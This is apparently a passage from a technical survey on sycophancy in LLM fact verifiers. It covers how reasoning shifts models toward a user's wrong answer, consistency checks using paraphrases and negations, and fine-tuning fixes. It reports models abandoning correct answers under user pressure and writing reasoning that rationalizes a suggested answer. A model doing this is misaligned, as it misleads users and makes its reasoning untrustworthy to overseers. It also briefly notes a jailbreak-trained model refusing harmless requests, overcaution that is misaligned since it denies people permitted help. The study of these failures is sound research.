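To see when a model gives in, Feng and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning from the three open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) into ten equal parts. After each part they added "Therefore, the best answer is" and looked at which answer the model favoured. They used a tool called the Tuned Lens, which converts the activations at each layer of a model into scores for possible next words. Their measure was

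$$\Delta L = \text{score of the original answer} - \text{score of the suggested answer},$$

so a negative value means that the model leans toward the suggestion.

When the prompt contained a suggestion, the models often leaned toward it before they had written anything. Merely asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened this initial leaning. The leaning then changed during the reasoning, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome. However, they had first sorted the cases by outcome. In one group, the direct answer didn't match the suggestion but the answer after reasoning did, so a shift in between was almost certain. The result shows that such shifts are gradual, but not how often the outcome was predictable from the start.

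Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested that more directly with three small models. They trained a classifier on each model's activations from before it wrote any reasoning, to predict whether the model would switch to a suggested answer. The classifier scored between 65% and 82%, where guessing would score 50%. A model's initial leaning therefore makes a switch more likely but does not determine it.

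A model may also commit to an answer early in the text. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied small reasoning models on science questions that they could usually answer. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, where it mentioned the destroyed village and switched to the user's answer.

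Duszenko looked for such turning points by having the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted if it lowered the share of correct endings by at least 50 percentage points. In the one model tested this way, these sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. The paper counts 1,462 of them in 509 pieces of reasoning, only 101 of which ended in the user's answer. That count is surprisingly high, because accuracy can't keep falling by 50 points unless it recovers in between, so the 5% to 15% range is best treated as approximate.

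If models commit this early, a program that checks only the finished reasoning will usually be too late to prevent the error. Removing the opinion beforehand is simpler.

### Faulty justifications in the written reasoning

A verifier can give a biased verdict without biased reasoning, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues examined the reasoning in cases where the model had followed the suggestion. Three doctoral students labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. The researchers found five main faults on questions with a correct answer. The illustrations below are invented.

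| Fault | How it could look in a fact check |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Lists sources that call Shakira Colombian, then returns "supported" for "Shakira is Canadian" |
| Factual error | States that Shakira was born in Toronto |
| Calculation error | Works out that a cut from $100 million to $99 million is 10% |
| Overlooked condition | Checks a claim about last year against figures from ten years ago |
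| Forced reasoning | Argues that recording with Canadian musicians makes Shakira Canadian "in a sense" |

The most common problem was inconsistency between the reasoning and the verdict. A program could catch much of it by using a second model to identify which verdict the reasoning supports, then comparing that with the verdict returned. *MONICA* (2025), which describes a method for correcting sycophancy during reasoning, also scores the answer reached in the reasoning separately from the final answer.

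On questions without a correct answer, the main fault was one-sidedness. A user asked whether a novelist who was disturbed by his enjoyment of writing torture scenes should stop writing them, and suggested that he should. Qwen listed ethical and psychological concerns, gave almost no weight to the scenes' importance to the book, and agreed. This fault is harder to catch because each sentence can be reasonable on its own. In a fact check, it would mean quoting only the evidence that supports the user's view.

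Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, which goes further than their evidence. Models also make calculation errors without any suggestion, and reasoning that ends in a wrong answer must go wrong somewhere. The researchers did not label ordinary mistakes for comparison. They do show that the bias is hard to see. Suggestions hardly changed the length, vocabulary or emotional tone of the reasoning. Even when reasoning led a model away from a suggestion it would otherwise have followed, the model usually didn't mention the suggestion.

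### Biased reasoning and biased answers in newer models

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasoning and the answer separately in five more recent models. It used questions about images, including clock faces, maths diagrams and pathology slides, and kept only those that a model had first answered correctly. A user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged every response, including their own, on whether the model had given in to the user in its reasoning and whether it had done so in its final answer. A third, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, settled their disagreements.

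| Model | Neither gave way | Both did | Reasoning only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.7% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 62.8% | 36.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 38.9% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 55.5% | 42.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 58.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

The last column is nearly empty, whereas sound reasoning followed by a biased answer was common in the older models that Feng and colleagues studied. Newer models may be more consistent, but each judge saw the reasoning and the answer together, which probably made its two labels agree more often. If the pattern is real, comparing the reasoning with the verdict would catch few errors in newer models, because when the verdict is wrong, the reasoning usually is too.

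Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning drives the answer. For questions on which a model had given in under all five kinds of pressure, they replaced its reasoning with the reasoning it had written before the user objected, but left the user's wrong assertion in the prompt. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on maths questions but only 31.4% on pathology questions. They suggest that reasoning gives more protection to answers that take several steps to work out than to answers that rest on a direct reading of the image.

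Weak knowledge may be another reason. The 150 pathology questions had yes/no answers, so guessing would get about 75 right, and the five models initially got between 79 and 99. Many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which models may abandon more easily when challenged.

Longer reasoning was not consistently linked to more or less sycophancy. But the experiment had no direct-answer condition, so it can't show whether reasoning made these models better or worse overall.

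### Checkable answers and prior knowledge

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested two current models with reasoning off and on, and separated cases where a model gave up an answer it knew from cases where it never knew the answer. A model first answered a question, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer three times. With reasoning off, eight models ended up accepting the wrong answer only 1.3% of the time on well-known facts, so there were almost no errors for reasoning to correct.

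Results differed on logic puzzles, where the researchers measured how hard a wrong answer was to check by the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. The models accepted 6.4% of the wrong answers that one clue could refute and 48.0% of those that needed 12 or 16. On the harder puzzles, they accepted the user's wrong answer 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% when they could not. Most of the apparent sycophancy here came from models following a confident-sounding user when they had no answer of their own.

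The table shows what changed on the harder puzzles, and on personal choices, when the two models reasoned as much as they could.

| | Claude Sonnet 5: off / maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna: off / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle before any pressure | 69.9% / 100% | 24.4% / 98.1% |
| Accepts the user's wrong answer | 19.2% / 0% | 12.5% / 0% |
| Endorses the user's personal choice | 44.2% / 25.2% | 91.0% / 89.6% |

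The figures for Sonnet 5 somewhat overstate how much reasoning helped, because the researchers left out replies that exceeded the length limit. These replies came from 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations. Among conversations with replies under both settings, Sonnet 5's acceptance rate fell by 7.8 points instead of 19.2. Still, neither model accepted a wrong answer on any reasoning question at maximum effort. On personal choices, which have no answer to work out, reasoning helped only Sonnet 5.

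### Factual questions answered from memory

Unlike a puzzle, a factual claim usually doesn't contain everything needed to check it. If a model doesn't know where somebody was born, it can't work that out by thinking longer. The closest test of this is by Liu and colleagues, who had three models answer Chinese yes/no questions without searching. Their published figures let us compare how much the user's opinion mattered with reasoning off and on.

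| Model | Accuracy gap between right and wrong users: off / on | Extra wrong answers when the user is wrong: off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 5.3 / 14.9 points | 6.2 / 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7 / 9.1 points | 1.1 / 7.0 points |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 10.6 / 10.1 points | 9.1 / 10.0 points |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, reasoning made Qwen-Plus, Doubao and DeepSeek more accurate, but it also made Qwen-Plus and Doubao depend much more on the user's opinion. DeepSeek's dependence stayed about the same. Much of the change involved questions that a model had called "Uncertain" when the user gave no opinion. With reasoning on, a wrong opinion led Qwen-Plus to give the user's answer on 56.1% of these questions and Doubao on 39.8%, both much higher than with reasoning off. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 questions, the rate again rose sharply for Qwen-Plus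 and Doubao but barely changed for DeepSeek (19.2% to 21.2%).

These percentages apply to a small share of the questions, since Qwen-Plus with reasoning was initially uncertain about only 9.5% of them. But a verifier should return "not enough evidence" in these cases, and reasoning turned many of them into confident errors.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) points to a possible cause. It tested 14 reasoning models on questions they had to answer from memory, with no user opinions included. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it sometimes led the models to invent details that supported their existing beliefs. A user's opinion could give them another belief to support in this way.

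### Reasoning over supplied evidence

A model that is given evidence can check it while reasoning. Shapira and colleagues found that when a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contradicting claim from a seemingly reliable source, models more often sided with the source. This is encouraging for verifiers that have good documents, but it doesn't show that reasoning caused this.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested reasoning on fact verification itself, with evidence supplied. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a very small model, was less accurate when asked to reason step by step than when asked to answer directly. After training on about 24,000 examples with written reasoning, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 57.5% without the reasoning step. So a small model may need training before reasoning over evidence helps. Reasoning can also make a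 verifier too strict, as when it led Gemini to reject more true medical presuppositions.

Rao and colleagues did not vary the framing, and Liu and colleagues gave their models no evidence to check claims against. Nobody has compared a verifier's flip rates with and without reasoning on the same documents. Until someone does, it seems best to remove the user's opinion before the model reasons. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 19 points when the prompt contained no opinion.

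## Checking a claim in several wordings and in the negative

A model can reason at length about one wording of a claim and still give a different verdict on another. A verifier can check for this by prompting the model with several paraphrases of the claim and with its negation, each in a separate call. It then combines the verdicts, or abstains if they conflict.

Every paraphrase of "Shakira is Canadian" should be labeled "refuted", and "Shakira is not Canadian" should be labeled "supported". "Not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" should stay the same when a claim is negated, because evidence that doesn't settle a claim doesn't settle its negation either. *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) used this logic to decide which of a model's statements to trust. A statement passed only if the model labeled it true and its negation false, or the reverse. One model accepted both "One is a number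 that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero".

### Correcting for a lean toward yes

Some models tend to output "yes" whatever the question. Paraphrases alone won't reveal this bias because it affects them all in the same way, but also checking the negation can, because a "yes" to the negation implies that the claim is false.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the claim and $q$ the probability that it gives to the negation. They should add up to 1, which *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes as the simplest form of consistency. (Some truth probes, which a later section covers, learn from the same rule.) Now suppose that the model's unbiased estimate is $t$ and that its lean adds the same amount $b$ to both answers:

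$$p = t + b, \qquad q = (1 - t) + b.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $b$, and adding them removes $t$. This gives

$$t = \frac{p + 1 - q}{2}, \qquad 2b = p + q - 1.$$

If $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, the balanced estimate is $(0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55$, and $p + q - 1 = 0.3$, so the lean added 0.15 to each answer. Asking only about the claim might have led the verifier to return "supported". With an estimate of 0.55, it should search for better evidence and abstain if it finds none.

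A strict threshold also filters out most contradictions. For the balanced estimate to reach 0.9, $p$ must exceed $q$ by at least 0.8, which keeps $p + q - 1$ between -0.2 and 0.2. With several paraphrases, the program can average the probabilities for the positive and negative versions separately before applying the formula.

The prompt has to ask how likely the claim is to be true, not how likely the label "supported" is. If there is little evidence, a model could reasonably give "supported" a probability of 0.1 for both the claim and its negation. The formula would then give a strong lean toward no, even though the low probabilities only reflected the lack of evidence.

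### Where the correction breaks down

The formula assumes an equal lean on both wordings. That can't be exactly right near certainty, since a probability of 0.95 can't rise by 0.15. A model that overlooks the word "not" is a bigger problem. It gives the claim and its negation the same probability, so the balanced estimate is always 0.5, and the verifier discards even the model's confident, correct verdicts.

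*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) suggests that models could often give a claim and its negation the same verdict. When the researchers negated a prompt, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. However, the models had to produce an alternative answer rather than judge a claim.

The correction also does nothing about sycophancy. If the user says "I'm certain Shakira is Canadian", $p$ goes up and $q$ goes down. Suppose the unbiased estimate is 0.5 and the user's opinion moves each answer by 0.2. Then $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.3$. These add up to 1, so the balanced estimate is still 0.7. The program therefore has to hide the opinion before it asks about either wording.

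*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) compares a claim with alternatives that contradict it, instead of negating it with "not". A model with no information about a person might give 60% confidence to each of "born in 1980" and "born in 1990". The paper's method, DINCo, adds up the confidence in the claim and its alternatives and, if the total exceeds 1, divides the claim's confidence by that total. With only these two years, the result is $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$, and more years would lower it further.

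DINCo assumes that the lean multiplies every answer by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount to each. For 0.7 and 0.6, division gives 0.54, close to the 0.55 above. The two methods differ more for 1.0 and 0.5, where division gives 0.67 and the formula gives 0.75.

On two sets of short factual questions, DINCo reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.077 and 0.092 compared with the best alternative. Some of that reduction may come from DINCo also counting how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the total confidence tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. The bias seems to grow where the model's knowledge is weak, so a verifier should estimate it for each claim rather than once for the whole model.

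### Models that contradict themselves

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, measured how often models contradict themselves when they act as judges. They asked 14 models whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. In the task closest to fact verification, they had the model act as a "rigorous fact checker" and judge 1,000 answers to questions about common misconceptions, without giving it any evidence. They asked in one prompt whether the answer was truthful and in another whether it was not truthful, so answering yes to both or no to both was a contradiction.

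| Model | Contradictions, truthful | Contradictions, toxic | Lean toward yes (all four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 2.1% | −1.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 4.8% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 3.2% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 7.4% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 34.2% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 44.9% | −18.2 |

The last column shows how far the share of "yes" answers was above or below 50%, which is half of $p + q - 1$ for the whole test. A model can have a small value here and still contradict itself often. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on most of the truthfulness questions, but its double yeses and double noes cancelled out, so it had almost no overall lean. This is another reason to apply the correction claim by claim.

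Randomness explains only a little of this. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its answers disagreed 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.69% across the two wordings. Written reasoning did not prevent the inconsistency either. In a task on harmful requests, GPT-5 described one response as too vague to help someone steal from a charity. When asked whether the response had avoided giving such help, GPT-5 called the same text specific and actionable.

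The direction of the lean is harder to establish. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on legal texts and concluded that in English they lean toward the word "no", even when "no" means agreement. The published counts don't really support this. For questions such as "Do you disagree that this is a definition?", Braun compared the number of noes, which mean that it is a definition, with how often the models had chosen the opposite answer to a neutral question. When the plain yes/no questions are combined with the "disagree" versions, most of the models lean toward yes, with a $p + q - 1$ of between +0.17 and +0.29 for four of them and −0.07 for GPT-4o.

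A model's answers still need to be compared when its prompt tells it to be consistent. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of sets of reworded logic problems, and that changing the prompting technique did not change this figure. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt meant to keep its forecasts for claims and their negations consistent. The forecasts were still badly inconsistent in 37% of cases.

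### Abstaining when the verdicts conflict

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) tested abstention on 800 answers to factual and scientific questions, half of them wrong. They asked the model in one call whether it could verify the answer and in another whether it could refute it. The program gave a verdict only if exactly one of these succeeded. The table shows the outcomes for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

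| Can verify | Can refute | Share of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 22.8% | Judged correct |
| No | Yes | 35.7% | Judged incorrect |
| Yes | Yes | 31.0% | Abstains |
| No | No | 10.6% | Abstains |

Macro F1 rose from 0.66 with a single true-or-false question to 0.74, but the second score covers only the 58% of answers that received a verdict. Any method that skips hard questions looks better in such a comparison. The program does seem to have skipped answers that were hard to judge. If F1 is roughly equal to accuracy here, and the single question was also right on about 74% of the answers that received a verdict, it was right on only about 55% of the skipped ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

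How often the program abstains, and why, depends heavily on the model. On SimpleQA, the GPT models responded 59% of the time that they could both verify and refute the same answer, compared with 20% for the Claude models. The Claude models could do neither 30% of the time, and the GPT models almost never. The program should not convert these outcomes into the verdicts "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", because those verdicts describe sources and these models had none. A verifier that contradicts itself should report that it has no reliable verdict and pass the claim to another model or a person.

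There is less evidence on paraphrases of factual claims. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores each possible label across a set of paraphrases and returns every label that remains plausible. Returning both "true" and "false" therefore amounts to abstaining. The paper reports better robustness to rewording in a preliminary test on FEVER with one small model, Qwen3-8B. None of these studies measured whether combining verdicts lowers the flip rate between neutral and loaded versions of a claim.

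### DeFrame and the opposite framing

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tries to produce a single answer that is valid under both framings of a question. It addresses fairness, where a model might reject "men are more rational than women" but accept "women are more emotional than men". DeFrame calls the model four times per question, to answer it, rewrite it in the opposite framing, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise the first answer using that guideline.

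Each item in the main test, BBQ, has a scenario about two people from different social groups and a question, such as which of them behaved badly. The scenario doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is always "Unknown". DeFrame cut the bias score by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

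Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the gap between framings for Llama 3.1 8B on three BBQ topics and on a separate test of harmful answers.

| Steps | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revise the answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Write a guideline, then revise | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
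| Add the opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The opposite framing made a clear difference for disability but very little for the rest. Most of the improvement came from having the model answer again with fairness in mind. The whole method removed less than half of the gap on harmful answers.

These results may not carry over to fact verification. A model that answered "Unknown" to every BBQ question would score perfectly on both bias and framing, much like a verifier that always returns "not enough evidence". DeFrame also doesn't check whether the answers to the two framings agree. Its framings are often different claims; for example, a person can be both rational and emotional.

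### Bad paraphrases and bad negations

Comparing verdicts works only if the rewordings keep the claim's meaning. "Shakira was born in Canada" is a bad paraphrase of "Shakira is Canadian", because someone born elsewhere can later become a Canadian citizen, and the two claims would then deserve different verdicts. A disagreement between paraphrases may therefore come from a bad paraphrase rather than an unstable verifier. The same-question test used to build counterfactual pairs would remove some of these bad paraphrases.

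A negation is wrong if "not" applies to the wrong part of the sentence. The negation of "All the city's schools lost funding" is "At least one of the city's schools did not lose funding", but a model could easily write "None of the city's schools lost funding". If half the schools lost funding, both the claim and the bad negation are false. A good verifier might give each a probability of 0.05, which the formula would combine into an estimate of 0.5. The program would then abstain, even though the verifier had correctly judged the claim false.

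Models can also fail to account for a correctly placed "not". According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama 2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?" Swapping one entity for another avoids the word "not", but it may not negate the claim. "Shakira is Colombian" isn't the negation of "Shakira is Canadian", since people can have two nationalities. Putting "It is false that" in front of the whole claim negates it correctly but makes the sentence clumsier. If the claim already contains a "not", the result is a nested negation, and GPT-5.4 was consistent on only half of those.

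Negation also leaves presuppositions in place. "The 1928 Oscar did not go to a Bollywood film" still takes a 1928 Oscar for granted.

### Consistent errors and the cost of checking

Consistency is necessary for judging a claim and its negation correctly, but it is not sufficient. If a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.95 in every wording and gives its negation 0.05, it passes every check, and the balanced estimate is still 0.95. The checks also miss claims like "Alice has never lost an election", which are true in every wording but misleading. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* makes a similar objection to fact-checkers built on formal logic.

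These checks require more calls and produce fewer verdicts. Asking the two questions separately roughly doubled the tokens in the tests by Allen and colleagues. Three paraphrases and three negations would take six calls. A single call can ask for all the probabilities, but the model can then adjust the later numbers to fit the earlier ones and hide the contradiction. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models rate three exhaustive options together and scaled the ratings to add up to 1. The probabilities improved somewhat, but there was no confirmed gain in accuracy.

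A verifier can save more work by searching once and using the same documents for every wording, which also ensures that any disagreement comes from the wording. It could then check one negation of every claim, even when the first answer was confident, because a strong bias toward answering yes also produces confident answers. It would need paraphrases only when it gives inconsistent answers to the claim and its negation.

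## Fine-tuning on examples where the user's opinion is irrelevant

Checking a claim in several wordings adds model calls to every fact check. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples, instead requires most of the extra computation only once, during training. If it works, the model returns the same verdict whatever the user believes, and the program can leave the user's opinion in the prompt.

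### True and false claims with random opinions

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, built their training examples from 17 public datasets of labelled texts. One dataset labels the sentence "this movie is great" as positive sentiment. That gives a true claim (the sentence is positive sentiment) and a false one (it is not positive sentiment). They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. One example looks like this:

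| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford with a PhD in linguistics from MIT |
| Stated belief | Disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment |
| Question | Does the model agree or disagree with the claim? |
| Correct answer | Agree |

Since the opinions are random, a model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user is right half the time, so training favors neither strategy.

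Wei and colleagues also removed claims that the model could not classify correctly. They took 100,000 examples, deleted the users' opinions, tested the model on each claim, and dropped from that model's training set any example it got wrong. They reasoned that a model can't learn to answer according to a claim's truth, regardless of the user's opinion, if it can't already classify the claim correctly. The correct answers would look random, and the model might learn to answer at random.

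Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with 8 to 540 billion parameters, received this fine-tuning and were tested on two kinds of question. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer, the fine-tuned models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The other test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, which a user claiming to be a mathematics professor endorsed. Before fine-tuning, all four models tended to agree with the user, although the three larger ones rejected nearly all the sums when nobody endorsed them. After fine-tuning, those three rejected nearly all the sums whether or not the user endorsed them.

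The fine-tuning hardly changed the models' general abilities. Scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, moved by between −1.6% and +0.6%. The same amount of further general training, without the new examples, moved them by between −3.6% and +0.7%. The method required mixing some general training data with the new examples. Training for more than about 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again on the survey questions.

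### Where the training failed

The smallest model ended up agreeing with every false sum. One of the 62-billion-parameter models also behaved erratically without the filter, but it was nearly perfect once the claims it had misjudged were removed. Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model was mostly guessing. Guesses between two options are right half the time, so many claims it did not understand would have passed the filter.

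A shortcut in the training data may be another reason. As the paper describes the data, every true claim has the form "X is Y" and every false claim has the form "X is not Y". A model could get nearly all the training examples right by looking for "is not", without judging the claims. A model following that rule would agree that 1 + 1 = 956446, as the smallest model did. The larger models can't have relied on it much, since they rejected the sums. But training on claims that a model can't judge would push it toward this kind of shortcut, which is one more reason to filter them out. Anyone reusing the method could also write false claims without a "not", by attaching the wrong label to a text.

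A bigger limitation is that the tests included only false sums that the user endorsed, so a model that rejected every sum would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues wanted to include correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them as correct even when no user opinion was given.

### A reward that needs no correct answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained models without labeling which answers were correct. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for getting honest survey answers when nobody can check them.

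For each true/false question, the model writes 64 responses to the same prompt, which includes a user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". A response earns more if its answer turns out to be more common among the 64 than they predicted, and if its own prediction is accurate. Leaving out the part for accurate predictions, the reward is

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of responses giving this answer}}{\text{share predicted for this answer}}.$$

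In an invented example, the user insists that a false statement is true. All 64 responses predict that 55% of responses will answer "true", but 40% do. Each "false" response scores $\ln(0.60/0.45) \approx 0.29$ and each "true" response scores $\ln(0.40/0.55) \approx -0.32$, so training favours "false".

The survey method relies on people's tendency to expect a view to be more common if they hold it themselves. Your own honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than the group predicts. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, honest responses also score higher on average than sycophantic ones in a large enough group. The proof requires well-calibrated predictions. If all 64 responses had predicted only 30% "true", following the user would have scored higher. In four of five training runs, sycophancy rose for a while before it fell.

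The theory doesn't explain why rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions, which ignores the answer, still cut the flip rate by 14 points. "Honest" here means faithful to what the model believes, so if the belief is wrong, the reward preserves the error.

### Comparison with the synthetic data

Mytsyk and colleagues compared their reward with other training methods on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. They wrote 1,000 true/false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths, and kept 100 for testing. Their "sycophancy score" is the flip rate between prompts with and without the user's statement, excluding questions where the program could not read one of the answers. They also report accuracy with and without the statement.

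*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival method, SMART, which rewards reasoning steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. Another rival, pinpoint tuning, retrains only the small parts of the model that contribute most to sycophancy. Before training, the flip rate was 23% or 24% under the standard prompt.

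| Training method | Flip rate after | Change in accuracy with the user's statement | Flip rate after, prediction prompt | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Serum reward | 4% | +13 points | 7% | 85 |
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 | 2% | 1 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 | 19% | 1 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | 16% | at least 10 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 | 2% | 62 |

(The last column is scaled so that synthetic data equals 1.) Synthetic data did best under the standard prompt, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the Truth Serum reward. It cut the flip rate from 0.24 to 0.01 and raised accuracy with the user's statement from 0.77 to 0.99. The Truth Serum reward has the advantage of being the only one of the five methods that needs no correct answers, but a fact-checking organisation with an archive of checked claims already has plenty.

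The 0.99 needs some caution because this adaptation of Wei and colleagues' method changed an important detail. The user's statement in this dataset always favors the wrong answer, in both training and testing. A model could therefore have learned to contradict the user whenever there is a statement and to answer from knowledge otherwise, which would produce almost the same scores. Randomizing the user's opinions in training would have prevented this, and a few test questions where the user was correct would have revealed it.

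The gains mostly held when the models were tested with a different prompt from the one used in training. The Truth Serum model was trained with the prompt that asks for a prediction, and it still improved under the standard one. The synthetic-data model was trained with the standard prompt and also improved under the prediction prompt. The exception was pinpoint tuning, whose accuracy under the unfamiliar prompt fell by 12 points with the user's statement and 15 without it.

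Mytsyk and colleagues trained four more small models with the Truth Serum reward. Only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on the true/false questions, and only under the prediction prompt. They had to choose its checkpoint by hand, because further training made it give the same answer to every question, which brings the flip rate to zero.

Another test used conversations in which a user keeps pressing the model for five turns. All five models resisted the pressure for more turns on average, and the increase was significant for three of them. But the models had been trained on the same kind of conversation, so this doesn't show that training on one dataset carries over to another. On questions with a false presupposition, where always giving the same answer doesn't help, the four additional models changed by between −0.2 and +0.3 turns, and none of these changes was significant.

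### Training a model to match its own neutral answer

Consistency training aims at framing invariance directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first had a model answer a plain question. They then added a user who preferred a wrong answer, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. A second version of the method trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its words. For the part of the text that both prompts share at the end, it minimises the average of

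$$\left\| h_{\text{new}}(\text{question with opinion}) - h_{\text{old}}(\text{plain question}) \right\|^2,$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the model before and during training.

Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice science and reasoning questions and tested on MMLU. Each cell below gives how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, then its accuracy with no suggestion.

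| Model | Before | Matching its own words | Matching its own activations | Copying an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 49% / 61% | 62% / 62% | 64% / 59% | 62% / 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 68% / 81% | 80% / 82% | 80% / 83% | 73% / 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% / 90% | 89% / 89% | 87% / 88% | 81% / 66% |

The last column shows that reusing old training data can make a model worse. The target answers in that data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training Gemini on them lowered its accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic. Using the model's own answers avoids this, though Gemini had much less room to improve than the Gemma models.

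Like the Truth Serum reward, consistency training does not correct the model's existing errors, and it teaches the model to repeat them under every framing.

This fine-tuning can also teach a model to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues used the same method to make Gemini refuse harmful requests hidden in role-play or other disguises. Training it to respond as it had to the undisguised requests cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 68% to 3%. But Gemini also began refusing harmless requests that looked suspicious, and the share of these it answered fell from 98% to 73% on one test. The equivalent in fact verification would be a model that stops reacting to the difference between "slashed" and "reduced".

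Except for the false-presupposition conversations, all of these experiments dealt with a user's opinion or pushback. Consistency training would be easy to extend to loaded wording, since it only needs two versions of the same claim. FrameRef already has well over 100,000 reworded claims, but somebody would have to remove the ones whose meaning changed, because training on them would teach the model to overlook real differences.

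### Losing the ability to use evidence

*Room to Reconsider* points out that sycophancy studies mostly count the correct answers a model abandons. Ma and colleagues also counted the wrong answers a model corrects after seeing evidence, including on the fact-verification dataset EX-FEVER. They trained models on pairs of replies, making the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. In one training set, the better reply always kept a correct answer when the user pushed back. A joint set also included pairs in which the better reply changed a wrong answer when the prompt supplied evidence. The table shows the change in percentage points on EX-FEVER.

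| Model | Training | Abandons a correct verdict under pressure | Corrects a wrong verdict after a reference note | Corrects it when the user presents the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
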